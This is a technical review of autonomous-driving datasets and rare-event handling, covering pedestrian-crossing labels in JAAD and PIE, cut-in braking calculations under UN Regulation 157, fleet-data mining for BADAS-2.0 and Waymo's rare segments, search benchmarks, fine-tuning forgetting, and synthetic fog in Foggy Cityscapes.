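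JAAD is small. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017) describes 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds, selected from 240 hours of driving, so the whole dataset lasts between about half an hour and an hour and a half. The clips come from North America and Europe, according to *Action and intention recognition of pedestrians in urban traffic* (2018). The dataset has boxes around 2,793 pedestrians, but *Learning Pedestrian Actions to Ensure Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that only 686 of them have behaviour labels, such as walking, standing, looking at the traffic or crossing.

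The labels give the times of behaviours as well as their names. In an example from *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (2016), a pedestrian begins crossing 0.2 seconds into a nine-second clip and finishes at 8.4 seconds. A glance starts at 0.3 seconds and ends at 1.9 seconds. Researchers can use these times to study whether people look before or after they step out. But this clip shows only 0.2 seconds before the crossing starts, so it would be almost useless for learning to predict one.

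The team behind JAAD also made PIE, which has almost ten times as many frames and follows each pedestrian for longer. It logs the recording car's speed, position and heading, which researchers need to work out how much time a driver had. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) notes that PIE's pedestrians vary more in appearance and behaviour than JAAD's, but that all the recordings come from Toronto in clear weather.

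PIE's labels cover everyone near the road, whether or not they interact with the car, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). They include each person's actions, gestures, direction of attention and intention to cross. Intention is a separate label because someone may want to cross but wait for a gap. It is also less certain than the others, because researchers can check from the video whether someone crossed but must rely on human judgement for whether they wanted to.

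The most useful JAAD label for jaywalking is whether a pedestrian crossed at a designated place. A team can use it to count the crossings made elsewhere and score a model on them separately. They should do this before relying on a JAAD score, because *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* describes the recordings as focused on intersections, whereas most American pedestrian deaths happen away from intersections. A model could do well on JAAD by learning to recognise a crosswalk with someone standing beside it, and would then repeat the assumption in Uber's software that pedestrians cross at crosswalks.

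The "looking" label has a similar weakness. Someone who looks towards an approaching car may be about to cross, and a network can learn to use this cue. The dashboard video from Tempe shows the woman turning to look at the car only about one second before impact, so a prediction that depended on her glance would have come too late.

### Why a good crossing score may not transfer

Researchers use JAAD in two versions. According to *High Efficiency Pedestrian Crossing Prediction* (2022), the smaller version, JAAD-beh, contains 495 people who are crossing and 191 who are about to cross. JAAD-all adds about 2,100 who are not crossing. People who are crossing therefore make up 72% of JAAD-beh but 18% of JAAD-all.

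This difference can turn a useful predictor into a poor one, even if it recognises individual behaviour equally well. Suppose, for illustration, that a network correctly flags 80% of crossers and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else.

| Share of pedestrians who cross | Share of the network's warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 72%, as in JAAD-beh | 91% |
| 18%, as in JAAD-all | 46% |
| 1%, an assumed busy pavement | 4% |

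In the last row, the network gives about 25 false warnings for every correct one. A car that braked hard each time would be very unpleasant to ride in and dangerous to follow. Uber added its one-second delay to address the same kind of problem, but the delay that reduced false alarms also made the car slower to react to real emergencies.

Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser. AUC would be identical in all three rows because it doesn't depend on what share of people cross. It is useful for comparing networks but doesn't show how often a car would brake unnecessarily. To measure that, a team has to test the network on continuous driving, including all the people who never leave the pavement.

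The extra people in JAAD-all don't fully solve this problem. *TrajFusionNet* describes them as away from the road, so a network can classify many of them as not crossing by position alone. Someone waiting at the kerb for a friend is much harder to distinguish from someone about to cross. PIE should be better for this because it labels everyone near the road, but it gives a network no examples of pedestrians in rain to learn from. A person hurrying across in the rain with their head down may look quite different from anyone in the training data.

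JAAD and PIE also differ in camera and city, and PIE contains continuous driving instead of selected clips. Any of these differences could lower the score of a network trained on JAAD and tested on PIE. To measure how well the network predicts unusual behaviour, teams should therefore keep the city and camera fixed and compare crossings at marked places with crossings elsewhere.

### Lane changes in METEOR and highD

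A car that swerves into the gap ahead poses much the same problem as a jaywalker, because an approaching vehicle has to predict the movement before it is complete. METEOR, the Indian dataset on which Alpamayo 1.5 had trouble with unpredictable road users, includes labels for many such manoeuvres. It has more than 1,000 one-minute clips, or about 17 hours of video, with over two million annotated frames and more than 13 million boxes around vehicles and other road users.

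METEOR's labels for rare or interesting behaviour include cut-ins, sudden lane changes, zigzagging, speeding, running signals and driving in the wrong lane. A team can use these labels to find examples that would take a long time to find by eye. As with jaywalkers, the number of separate cut-ins matters more for training than the number of frames showing them.

Researchers need to know what ordinary lane changes look like to judge whether one is unusual. The highD dataset, released by researchers in Aachen in 2018, records ordinary lane changes on German motorways. They flew drones beside six stretches of motorway, filming about 420 metres of road at a time. In 16.5 hours they recorded about 110,000 vehicles and 5,600 complete lane changes, or about one for every 20 vehicles.

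Lane changes are therefore common, even on a short stretch of road, but they rarely leave the driver behind too little room to respond. Such cases are easy to measure from above, because both vehicles are fully visible and software can track their positions to within about ten centimetres. A camera in the following car has a worse view of the gap. Drivers are also unlikely to notice the drone, so they have little reason to change how they drive.

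The drones flew by day in sunny, calm weather. highD therefore records ordinary lane changes well in conditions that were already well covered, but it doesn't show how drivers change lanes in heavy rain or at night. It also covers only motorways, so its distances are a poor guide to city streets.

### Measuring how dangerous a cut-in is

Suppose that a car cuts in 20 metres ahead of an automated vehicle and is travelling 10 m/s more slowly. The automated vehicle takes 0.75 seconds to start braking. The other car keeps a constant speed, and braking takes full effect at once. If *g* is the gap, *v* the closing speed and *t* the delay, the braking needed to avoid a collision is

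a = v² / 2(g − vt)

The gap shrinks by 7.5 metres during the delay, leaving 12.5 metres in which the vehicle must slow by 10 m/s. It has to brake at 4 m/s², which is firm but manageable on most roads. If the gap were 15 metres at the start, only 7.5 metres would remain and the vehicle would have to brake at 6.7 m/s², close to the limit Uber had set in Tempe.

| Gap | Closing speed | Delay | Braking needed |
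|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 5 m/s | 0.75 s | 0.8 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 0.75 s | 4.0 m/s² |
| 15 m | 10 m/s | 0.75 s | 6.7 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 1.25 s | 6.7 m/s² |
| 20 m | 15 m/s | 0.75 s | 12.9 m/s² |

All five events would be labelled "cut-in", but the first hardly matters, while in the last an ordinary car couldn't brake hard enough to avoid a crash, even on a dry road. An extra half-second of delay has the same effect as shortening the gap by five metres. A dataset therefore has to record the gap, closing speed and timing of each cut-in as well as the label.

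UN Regulation 157 uses these quantities to set a legal test. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake on motorways without constant supervision by the driver. The test uses time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. If the other car keeps a constant lower speed, the system must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

This corresponds to braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. At 15 m/s, the gap is 24 metres. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the moment of measurement, when its front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking.

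The regulation also describes a competent, careful human driver, whom engineers can use as a standard for deciding which collisions a system should be able to prevent. The model has these parameters for a cut-in:

- the driver perceives a risk once the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane;
- the driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk;
- another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts;
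- braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s².

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this driver uses 11.5 metres before braking and about 9.5 metres while braking, so the gap must be at least 21 metres when the other car starts to drift. The 11.8 metres in the test applies to a later moment, so the difference in caution is smaller than it seems. A 1.9-metre-wide car in a 3.5-metre lane, moving sideways at 1 m/s, would take about 0.7 seconds to get from the first position to the second. The gap would shrink by about seven metres in that time, leaving 14. Without a record of when the gap was measured, a researcher could easily mistake one cut-in for two very different ones.

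How hard a car can brake also depends on the road surface. On ice, where a car might manage only 1 or 2 m/s², the table's second cut-in would cause a collision. Recordings of lane changes in bad weather therefore need measurements of the road surface as well as the vehicles.

### What counts as unusual depends on the place

The regulation's model driver responds when another car drifts 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. This makes sense on a motorway, where most drivers stay near the middle. In the traffic that METEOR records, where drivers often don't follow lanes, a car using this rule would keep braking for drivers who had no intention of cutting in.

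METEOR includes yielding among its rare or interesting behaviours, although drivers in many other places yield routinely. A network that had learned to expect other drivers to yield could pull out in front of someone who did not intend to slow down. A network trained only on METEOR might wait at a junction for a gap when other drivers were already yielding to it.

The same applies to people on foot. Arizona law required the woman in Tempe to use a crosswalk or give way to traffic, while in most of Britain it is legal to cross an ordinary road almost anywhere. The road layout also matters. The median on Mill Avenue had brick paving that looked like a path to the road, alongside signs telling people not to cross. After the crash, the city replaced the paving with rocks. A count in June 2018 found 66 pedestrians in a day on that stretch, compared with 16,800 northbound vehicles. The NTSB thinks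 a nearby concert probably inflated the pedestrian count. Uber's cars could have met far more jaywalkers elsewhere in Tempe than on this road.

Companies partly address these differences by preparing for one city at a time. According to Yoo and colleagues, each launch requires new data, changes to the model and safety tests, and Waymo served 11 American metropolitan areas in May 2026. A robotaxi has therefore probably encountered local habits before it carries passengers. But covering the world this way is slow, and it doesn't help much with visitors who drive or walk as they do at home.

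Datasets would be better if they separated how surprising a manoeuvre is from how dangerous it is. Surprise depends on local traffic, so a cut-in with a gap of ten metres may be unusually close on one road and average on another. The braking it requires, by contrast, depends on the gap, speed and delay, and is the same in Munich and Mumbai if these and the road surfaces are the same. Researchers can later work out what is unusual in each city if a dataset stores these measurements, but not if it stores only an annotator's opinion that a lane change was "sudden".

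### What teams can stage

Researchers cannot ethically stage these events in public traffic. A test driver who cuts in 15 metres ahead of a stranger at a closing speed of 10 m/s relies on that person, and on any driver behind, to brake almost as hard as their cars can, and nobody in either car has agreed to take part. Sending an actor to jaywalk in front of ordinary traffic would also endanger the actor.

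In some of the Munich motorway crashes in *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events*, drivers changed lanes at high speed without noticing stopped traffic. The same recordings show 3,748 vehicles standing in a driving lane, more than one an hour, although many were probably in traffic jams. A driver who changes lanes at 100 km/h and ends up behind a stationary vehicle approaches it at 28 m/s. By the formula above, the driver needs a gap of about 76 metres to stop, with a delay of 0.75 seconds and braking at 7 m/s².

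A team can stage nearly all of this on a test track with dummies and soft imitation cars. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicle safety, reproduced the Tempe crash with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle and the same model of Volvo, travelling at the same speed with its factory braking system switched on. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. This test used real sensors and brakes, and its result supports Volvo's simulation. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, got a similar result with a Volvo S90 that used the same generation of the technology, but only at speeds up to 60 km/h.

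On a track, engineers can also change one thing at a time. They can repeat a cut-in at 20, 18 and 16 metres until the system fails, then test whether a wet surface or a darker car makes it fail at a longer distance. Recordings from public roads almost never provide such a series, because two natural cut-ins differ in many ways.

The main weakness of track tests is that someone must decide in advance what the dummy will do. It follows a programmed path and doesn't hesitate, change its mind or look over its shoulder. Engineers who believed that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks might never program it to cross anywhere else. Recordings of real traffic are a better source of ideas for these tests, and drone footage or fleets' near-crash videos can supply the speeds and gaps. Each scenario should also have many variations. In Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, three of the 20 small changes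 to the woman's walk turned a near miss into a collision.

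## Searching fleet recordings for rare events: BADAS-2.0 and the Waymo end-to-end dataset

A fleet of a hundred cars can record almost 300,000 hours of driving a year. Some of those hours contain the near misses and badly timed crossings that engineers want to reproduce on a test track, but nobody can watch them all. Mining means searching these recordings for rare events worth labelling.

### How mining works

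A typical mining system repeats these steps:

1. Software cuts the recordings into clips of 10 to 30 seconds.
2. A program scores each clip for how likely it is to show something useful.
3. The program ranks the clips and sends those above a threshold to human reviewers.
4. The reviewers throw out the mistakes and label the rest.
5. Engineers retrain their model on the enlarged dataset, and may use the new model to score the archive again.

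Suppose one clip in 10,000 shows the event a team wants, and the scoring program flags 90% of those clips and 0.1% of the others. A million clips contain 100 such events. The program flags 90 of them along with about 1,000 ordinary clips, so reviewers watch about 1,090 clips instead of a million. The program misses the other ten events, and nothing in the process shows the team that they exist.

Which events it misses depends on the trigger, the signal that gives a clip a high score.

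| Trigger | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | A motion sensor records braking above a set limit | Near misses in which nobody braked |
| Model uncertainty | A detector reports low confidence, or two detectors disagree | Objects that the detector confidently overlooks |
| Text search | Software ranks images by how well they match a phrase | Small objects, and events that depend on movement |
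| Vision-language model | The model examines a clip and rates or describes it | Anything the camera doesn't show clearly |

Hard braking is the simplest trigger, and it does not depend on the detector. If a human driver brakes hard for someone in fog, the trigger fires even if the software never detected the person. On ice, tyres grip too little for the car to reach a threshold of 4 m/s², so a team that relied on this trigger would collect too few winter emergencies. It would also have missed the seconds before the Tempe crash, when the car slowed only gently.

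Text search is fast because the software converts each image into a list of numbers only once, then compares each search phrase with the stored lists. A vision-language model needs more computation, but it can follow a sequence of images and judge whether a pedestrian affected the traffic.

### BADAS-2.0: better at animals, little changed in fog

Nexar, the dashcam company whose customers recorded BDD100K, searched its archive for footage to train BADAS-2.0, which predicts from dashcam video whether the car carrying the camera is about to crash. *BADAS* (2025), which describes the first version, argued that the main obstacle was unsuitable training data rather than weak algorithms. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) describe the second version in *Beyond the Beep*. They work at Nexar, which also chose the test clips, so the figures below are the company's own.

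BADAS-1.0 was trained on about 40,000 labelled videos, few of which showed animals, night-time intersections or bad weather. To find more of these cases, Nexar ran it on millions of unlabelled drives and sent the clips with the highest predicted risk to annotators, who confirmed or rejected each one. Nexar also searched Atlas, its index of road footage, which people can query by weather, time of day, road type and detected objects. The labelled collection grew to 178,500 videos.

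| Labelled videos | BADAS-1.0 | BADAS-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | 20,000 | 24,100 |
| Negative examples | 20,000 | 119,500 |
| Hard braking | Not listed | 34,900 |

The total number of videos more than quadrupled, but the number of positive examples rose by only a fifth. Most of the new videos show situations in which the system should not give an alarm, including some where BADAS-1.0 had given a false alarm with high confidence.

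Nexar assembled 888 nine-second clips in ten groups for testing. In the results below, "in time" is the share of events the system warned of before they happened. F1 combines the share of events detected with the share of warnings that were right, and a perfect score is 1. The event counts for each group are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Events | In time, 1.0 | In time, 2.0 | F1, 1.0 | F1, 2.0 |
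|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 109 | 66.1% | 78.9% | 0.842 | 0.938 |
| Pedestrian | 79 | 94.9% | 93.7% | 0.929 | 0.981 |
| Intersection | 54 | 94.4% | 96.3% | 0.803 | 0.973 |
| Rain | 37 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 0.868 | 0.961 |
| Infrastructure | 32 | 68.8% | 90.6% | 0.807 | 1.000 |
| Passing or overtaking | 30 | 96.7% | 100% | 0.853 | 0.938 |
| Cyclist | 30 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0.896 | 0.923 |
| Motorcyclist | 25 | 92.0% | 96.0% | 0.960 | 0.980 |
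| Snow | 25 | 92.0% | 100% | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| Fog | 14 | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All | 435 | 85.5% | 91.3% | 0.875 | 0.964 |

BADAS-2.0 warned in time of 25 more events than BADAS-1.0, and 21 of those were in the animal and infrastructure groups. In rain and at intersections, BADAS-1.0 missed few events but raised many false alarms, and BADAS-2.0 raises far fewer. On a separate Nexar test of 1,344 clips, the false alarm rate fell from 10.9% to 4.6%, as expected with so many added negative examples.

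Goldshmidt and colleagues credit the clips from Atlas for the strong results in bad weather. This is doubtful for fog, because BADAS-1.0 had a perfect score there without those clips. Fourteen foggy collisions are also too few to show that either version is reliable in fog. A system that missed one in five would still catch all 14 about 4% of the time.

The test has no group for night, although intersections at night were one of the weaknesses Nexar set out to fix. Nexar also used BADAS-1.0 to help find the test clips, so events that the model could not recognise may be missing from the test. That would make both versions look better than they are.

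The improvement came with later warnings, on average 1.31 seconds before the event instead of 1.43. Goldshmidt and colleagues explain a similar pattern among their models of different sizes: a better model also catches events that develop late, which lowers its average. That doesn't explain the result for cyclists, where both versions caught the same number of events but the average warning time fell from 1.33 to 1.16 seconds. For pedestrians it fell from 1.68 to 1.32 seconds, although the new version caught one event fewer. At 50 km/h, a car travels five metres in the lost 0.36 seconds. BADAS-2.0 probably needs stronger evidence before it gives a warning.

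It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the mined data. The main network has 300 million parameters in both versions, but Nexar also changed the balance of positive and negative examples and how it adjusted the network during training. *Beyond the Beep* doesn't report training the old way on the new videos or the new way on the old 40,000, which would have helped separate these effects. The mined data are a plausible main cause, since the biggest gains match what Nexar added.

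One experiment does isolate the effect of a training step, though only for a much smaller version of the system. Without pretraining, this smaller network had an average precision of 69.3 on the ten-group test. When it was first trained to predict hidden parts of 2.25 million unlabelled Nexar videos, it reached 97.4. Ordinary driving footage can therefore be useful for training even if no reviewer labels it.

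### Waymo's 4,021 rare segments

Waymo's rare-event dataset is for end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. It consists of 4,021 segments of 20 seconds from Waymo's driving logs. Each segment includes video from eight cameras, the car's recent movement and a simple route instruction. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the dataset's length as about 12 hours, but the segments add up to 22.3 hours.

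Waymo's software had already labelled the objects in its logs and predicted their movements. The team wrote rules that searched these automatic labels for particular situations:

- construction, such as a closed road or someone in uniform directing traffic;
- intersections, including ones where another driver breaks the rules;
- pedestrians who behave unexpectedly, or who cross where weather or an obstacle hides them;
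- cyclists who lose control or ride in a group;
- cut-ins;
- manoeuvres on multi-lane roads, such as merging;
- manoeuvres on single-lane roads, such as passing an open car door;
- debris, animals, flooded roads and fires;
- emergency vehicles and other special vehicles.

A tenth category, "spotlight", holds challenging scenes that the team found with Google's Gemini model and selected by hand. An eleventh holds everything else.

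The team tested the procedure on 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. The automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and reviewers accepted 30% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the original distance. This share covers every situation the reviewers accepted, so a single one, such as a cyclist losing control, must be much rarer. At 0.03%, 22 hours of rare driving would come from roughly 70,000 hours of recording, if the rare segments were driven at average speed. *UniUGP* (2025), which uses the dataset to test a driving model, gives the share as 0.003%, which is ten times too low.

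Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest categories. No category covers fog, snow or darkness, although some segments show snow. Only one of the rules above mentions weather that hides a pedestrian. The published breakdown covers cities, road types and manoeuvres but not light or weather.

#### Scoring a planned path

In a rare situation, there may be several good ways to drive. Someone approaching a fallen scooter could brake or steer around it, and a model shouldn't lose points for choosing differently from the recorded driver. Waymo therefore had people rate alternative paths.

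For each segment, raters picked the moment when the car had to make a decision. A prediction model generated up to 64 possible paths, and software reduced these to about a dozen varied ones. The raters chose three, at least one of them good, and scored each out of 10. They took off two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or slow progress.

A new model's path receives points for being close to one of the three rated paths. The comparison uses the car's position after three and five seconds. At 11 m/s or more, the path gets the full rating if it is within one metre sideways and four metres lengthways after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. These limits shrink at lower speeds, to half at walking pace. Outside them, the score falls quickly:

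score = rating × 0.1^(r − 1)

Here *r* is the larger of the sideways and lengthways errors, each divided by its limit. Suppose a model's path is 1.2 metres to the side of a 10-point path after three seconds but within the limits after five. The three-second score is 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3, and the five-second score is 10, so the average is 8.2.

No path can score below 4, however dangerous it is. A model could therefore drive into a pedestrian in one segment out of 20 and still have a high average if it drove well in the other 19. The test also plays back a recording, so it can't measure how other road users would react to the planned path.

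Training on the dataset helped only a little in Waymo's own experiment. On a private set of similar scenes, a simple model scored 7.14 before training on the rare segments and 7.22 afterwards. Using all the cameras and generating several plans each added about as much again, raising the score to 7.30 and then 7.39.

### Rare does not have to mean dark or snowy

nuReasoning and KITScenes LongTail, both published in 2026, also collect rare situations, but with different selection methods.

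*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 20,000 clips from test cars operated by Motional, an automated-driving company. Gemini 3.1 Pro examined front-camera video from logs that Motional's engineers had already filtered, and rated each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10. Human experts then checked the clips that scored at least 5 and confirmed 81.72% of them. This share isn't comparable with the 30% in Waymo's search, because Waymo started with unfiltered driving. Neither figure shows how many rare events the search missed.

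A clip qualified for nuReasoning only if the unusual event changed how the car drove, for instance by making it brake or change lanes. This rule excludes odd but harmless sights, such as a horse in a distant field. It also excludes the most worrying failures, such as a car driving past a pedestrian in fog without slowing because nothing on board had detected them.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) introduces KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 scenarios. Researchers in Karlsruhe, where the KITTI dataset also comes from, recorded them over two years. They looked for night driving, bad weather, accidents, roadworks, closed roads and overtaking at over 100 km/h.

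| Dataset | Size | Selection | Darkness and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADAS-2.0 test set | 888 clips | Risk score, index search, people | Groups for rain, snow and fog, none for night |
| WOD-E2E | 4,021 segments | Rules, Gemini, people | No separate category |
| nuReasoning | 20,000 clips | Gemini, people | "Perception degradation" is one of the scenario types |
| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenarios | Chosen for unusual situations | Night and bad weather among the aims |

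All four would count as long-tail datasets, but a large long-tail dataset could consist almost entirely of roadworks and cut-ins in sunshine. Location also limits what mining can find. Motional recorded in Las Vegas and Los Angeles as well as in Boston and Pittsburgh, and no search will find a snowstorm in July recordings from Las Vegas. Someone who needs snow or darkness has to check how much of the dataset contains each, or set a quota for each condition before collecting.

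### When the search has the same weakness as the detector

If an archive holds 1,000 clips of pedestrians stepping into the road in fog, and a detector finds the pedestrian in 700 of them, a rule that searches for detected pedestrians in the road will flag those 700 clips. The detector will score 100% on a test set built from them, although its true score is 70%, and training on them will mainly give it examples of people it could already detect.

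Retraining on faint but detectable pedestrians may still help the detector find slightly fainter ones, and the next search would then add some of those to the training data. But the detector may miss a person who is nearly invisible to the camera however often the team repeats the search.

Waymo's rules have this weakness because they depend on automatic labels. Its reviewers can remove wrongly flagged clips, but they can't recover clips the rules missed because they never see them. A general image search doesn't rely on the car's own detector. Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAD*, measured how well such searches find rare things.

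They combined 423,798 images from 11 datasets, including KITTI, Cityscapes, nuScenes, BDD100K and ACDC. Annotators then inspected every image for 90 kinds of rare object or scene, such as wheelchairs, deer, fog and snow. This took eight months and, at over a minute per image, more than 7,000 hours of work, which shows why companies don't search whole archives by hand. Inspecting every image also let annotators label objects that an automatic search would have missed. The collection isn't a natural sample of driving, though, since the ACDC team recorded bad weather on purpose and the nuScenes team picked its scenes by hand.

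Embacher and colleagues gave each search method a description and had it rank all the test images. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 100% only if every correct image comes before every wrong one. The best method without extra training scored 14.27%. For a class with 100 correct images, its first 100 results would include about 18 of them on average.

Scores varied widely by subject and object size. Scenes such as fog, snow and tunnels were easier, with a best score of 25.95%, because they tend to fill the picture. Traffic signs were hardest, at 4.12%. The search model BLIP2 scored 13.5% on large objects and 1.5% on small ones. The benchmark left out images in which the object covered fewer than 50 pixels, so a search for distant objects in a real archive would probably do worse. Training BLIP2 on the new labels raised its overall score from 9.14% to 12.06%.

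Searches for cows often mistakenly returned signs with pictures of cows, and one search for fog returned dirty windscreens. Light fog at night would probably be hard to find too, judging by Yoo and colleagues' test of vision-language models.

These results are less discouraging for training than for testing. A team that wants some training examples of open car boots needs only the first search results to be mostly correct, and 88% of the first 50 were correct for that class. But measuring how often a detector misses people in fog requires a sample that doesn't depend on how easy those people are to find.

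### Finding what the first search missed

The simplest check is to have people review a random sample of the clips that the program didn't flag. If they watch 3,000 and find no missed events, the true rate of missed events is probably below one in 1,000 clips, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an archive of a million clips could still contain almost 1,000 missed events.

Weather records make such audits more efficient. Suppose that 1% of clips are foggy and that one foggy clip in 500 contains a pedestrian whom the search missed. Reviewers would find an average of 0.2 of these cases in 10,000 random clips, but 20 in 10,000 clips from foggy hours. A distant weather station can miss fog at the car, so reviewers should use its records to choose which clips to watch, not to label them, and should also check some hours with no reported fog.

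A thermal camera or radar can reveal some of the pedestrians that an ordinary camera misses. If one of these sensors detects something in the road and the ordinary camera does not, that disagreement is a reason to save the clip.

Detections from two sensors can also be used to estimate how many events both missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the camera finds 60 pedestrians, the thermal camera finds 50, and 40 appear in both lists. The thermal camera found 40 of the camera's 60, or two-thirds. If its 50 detections are also two-thirds of all pedestrians, there are 75 in total. The two lists contain 70 different people, so about five are missing. This estimate assumes the sensors fail independently. If dense fog or a parked van hides someone from both, the true number is higher.

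Later frames in a recording can reveal objects that the car missed in earlier ones. A car that misses a pedestrian at 50 metres may detect them at 15, when there is less fog between them. Software can then trace the person back through the recording and save the earlier frames as missed detections. Annotators for ACDC used video in a similar way to identify objects in dark images. This method fails when the pedestrian never becomes visible or turns back before the car gets close.

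Crash reports don't depend on sensors or software. A company can compare police reports and insurance claims with its cars' routes, save every recording of a crash and check what the detector found in the seconds before it. Near misses are seldom reported, so sudden braking or steering by human drivers is a better way to find them, at least on roads with enough grip.

No single remedy covers every failure, but a random audit is the only one that doesn't require guessing in advance where the search is weak. Even a small audit in each kind of weather is therefore worth doing. Reviewers should also have the other sensors' data, because they can't spot a person who isn't visible in the video.

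### What fine-tuning can make a model forget

After mining, engineers often fine-tune a large model by training it further on driving data. This can erase some of what the model learned earlier from general images. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in vision-language models. Companies adopt these models partly because they recognise things that driving datasets lack.

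They combined 15 sources, including WOD-E2E, into about 180,000 driving scenes. To find the rarest, they gave each element of a scene, such as a police officer or a goose, a rarity score:

rarity = log((N + α) / (n + α))

*N* is the number of images, *n* is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that stops extremely rare elements from dominating. They added up each image's scores, corrected for images that list many objects, and manually selected 1,000 of the highest-scoring scenes for testing.

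Each model described the notable objects in these scenes without being told what to look for. It received one point for an object it clearly mentioned and half a point for a vague mention. The retention rate is the score after fine-tuning divided by the score before. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, all out of 100:

| Fine-tuning method | Notable objects | Retention | Questions about traffic |
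|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | – | 28.7 |
| All weights | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Driving Expert Adapter | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 |

Adjusting all the weights made the model better at answering questions about traffic but worse at detecting rare objects. LoRA protected almost none of the model's older knowledge here, even though it freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of additional ones. The traffic answers got worse as well.

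Mao and colleagues' Driving Expert Adapter also freezes the original model. It adds learned prompts that depend on the question and several small modules for different driving situations. Another network selects which modules to use for each scene. The adapter reduced the loss, but the model was still about a fifth worse at detecting rare objects than before it was trained on any driving data.

Mao and colleagues also conclude that varied training data reduce forgetting, but their evidence is mixed. One model, InternVL2-4B, retained 35.9% after training on the DriveLM dataset and 53.5% after training on the BDD-X dataset. With LoRA and the varied collection, it retained 43.2%. The training methods may have differed, so this comparison makes the conclusion less certain but doesn't refute it.

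Some of the measured loss may come from a change in how the models answer. A model trained on short answers about traffic might stop mentioning a rock it could still identify if asked. But in one example, a fine-tuned model overlooked kerbs and rocks that its original version had recognised, and then planned an unsafe path.

A model's written answers also don't reliably predict how it will drive. On KITScenes LongTail, Wagner and colleagues compared the actions that models described with the paths they planned. Depending on the model, at least one described action disagreed with the planned path in 50 to 97% of scenarios, and in those cases the described action was usually the better one. A model that correctly describes a pedestrian in fog may therefore still fail to slow down, so engineers have to test its planned path as well as its answers.

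Mao and colleagues did not measure whether training on rare cases makes a model worse at everyday driving. The later warnings in BADAS-2.0 suggest that an improvement in one respect can hide a loss in another. Teams should therefore keep the ordinary clips and add the mined ones to them, an approach that worked with the ACDC images. They should also rerun the same test of everyday driving after each round of mining.

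## Adding weather and rare events by computer: from Foggy Cityscapes to generated driving scenes

Mining can't find an event that no car in the fleet recorded. If an archive has no pedestrians in dense fog, a team can add fog by computer to a recording of a pedestrian in clear air, build the scene in a simulator, or have a neural network generate a video of it.

| Method | What comes from real driving | Typical errors |
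|---|---|---|
| Altering a recording | Streets, road users, their movements and the labels | Wrong distances, dry roads in the rain, drivers who behave as if the air were clear |
| Simulation | Often nothing, although the labels are exact | Artificial appearance, incomplete sensor models, scripted behaviour |
| Generation | Anything from a full camera view to a map of lanes and boxes | Invented or missing objects, camera and lidar data that disagree |

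### Computing fog from distance

Foggy Cityscapes, which *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* introduced in 2017, adds fog to clear Cityscapes images. The standard model of a foggy photograph needs the clear image, the brightness of the fog and the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Distance is the hardest of these to get, because Cityscapes only has estimates from pairs of images taken side by side, and these have large holes and severe errors. The software therefore works in five steps:

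1. It calculates a rough depth for each pixel from the difference between the left and right images.
2. It divides the image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and treats each as a flat surface. A patch without reliable depth gets the surface of a similar patch nearby.
3. It converts depth, which is measured straight ahead, into distance along the line of sight. For a point 50 m ahead but 25 degrees to the side, the distance is 55 m.
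4. It calculates how much light from each point would survive the fog.
5. It adjusts the result to follow the edges in the colour image.

The software then mixes each pixel's colour with the colour of the fog. Nothing in the scene has moved, so the original labels still fit. The dataset has 550 carefully refined images with detailed labels and 20,000 more without them. Training on the dataset improved scores on 101 real foggy images.

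Errors in distance produce physically impossible fog. Suppose visibility is 100 m and a pedestrian stands 20 m away, in front of a wall at 60 m. About 55% of the light from the pedestrian should reach the camera, but only 17% of the light from the wall. If the software assigns the wall's distance to the pedestrian's arm, the arm nearly vanishes while the rest of the body stays visible.

Later work reduced these errors. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding* (2019) used the outlines of labelled objects to keep edges sharp in the distance map. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) started from computer-drawn streets, for which the exact distance to every pixel is known. Its fog looks more realistic than the fog in Foggy Cityscapes, but the streets are artificial.

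Correct labels can also be a problem when the fog is thick. With visibility of 50 m, only 0.25% of the light from a car 100 m away reaches the camera. A difference of 40 brightness levels between the car and the road shrinks to a tenth of a level, which an ordinary image file can't store. The pixels are still labelled "car", so the network has to learn to guess. A team should remove such labels or mark those pixels as invalid, as the ACDC annotators did.

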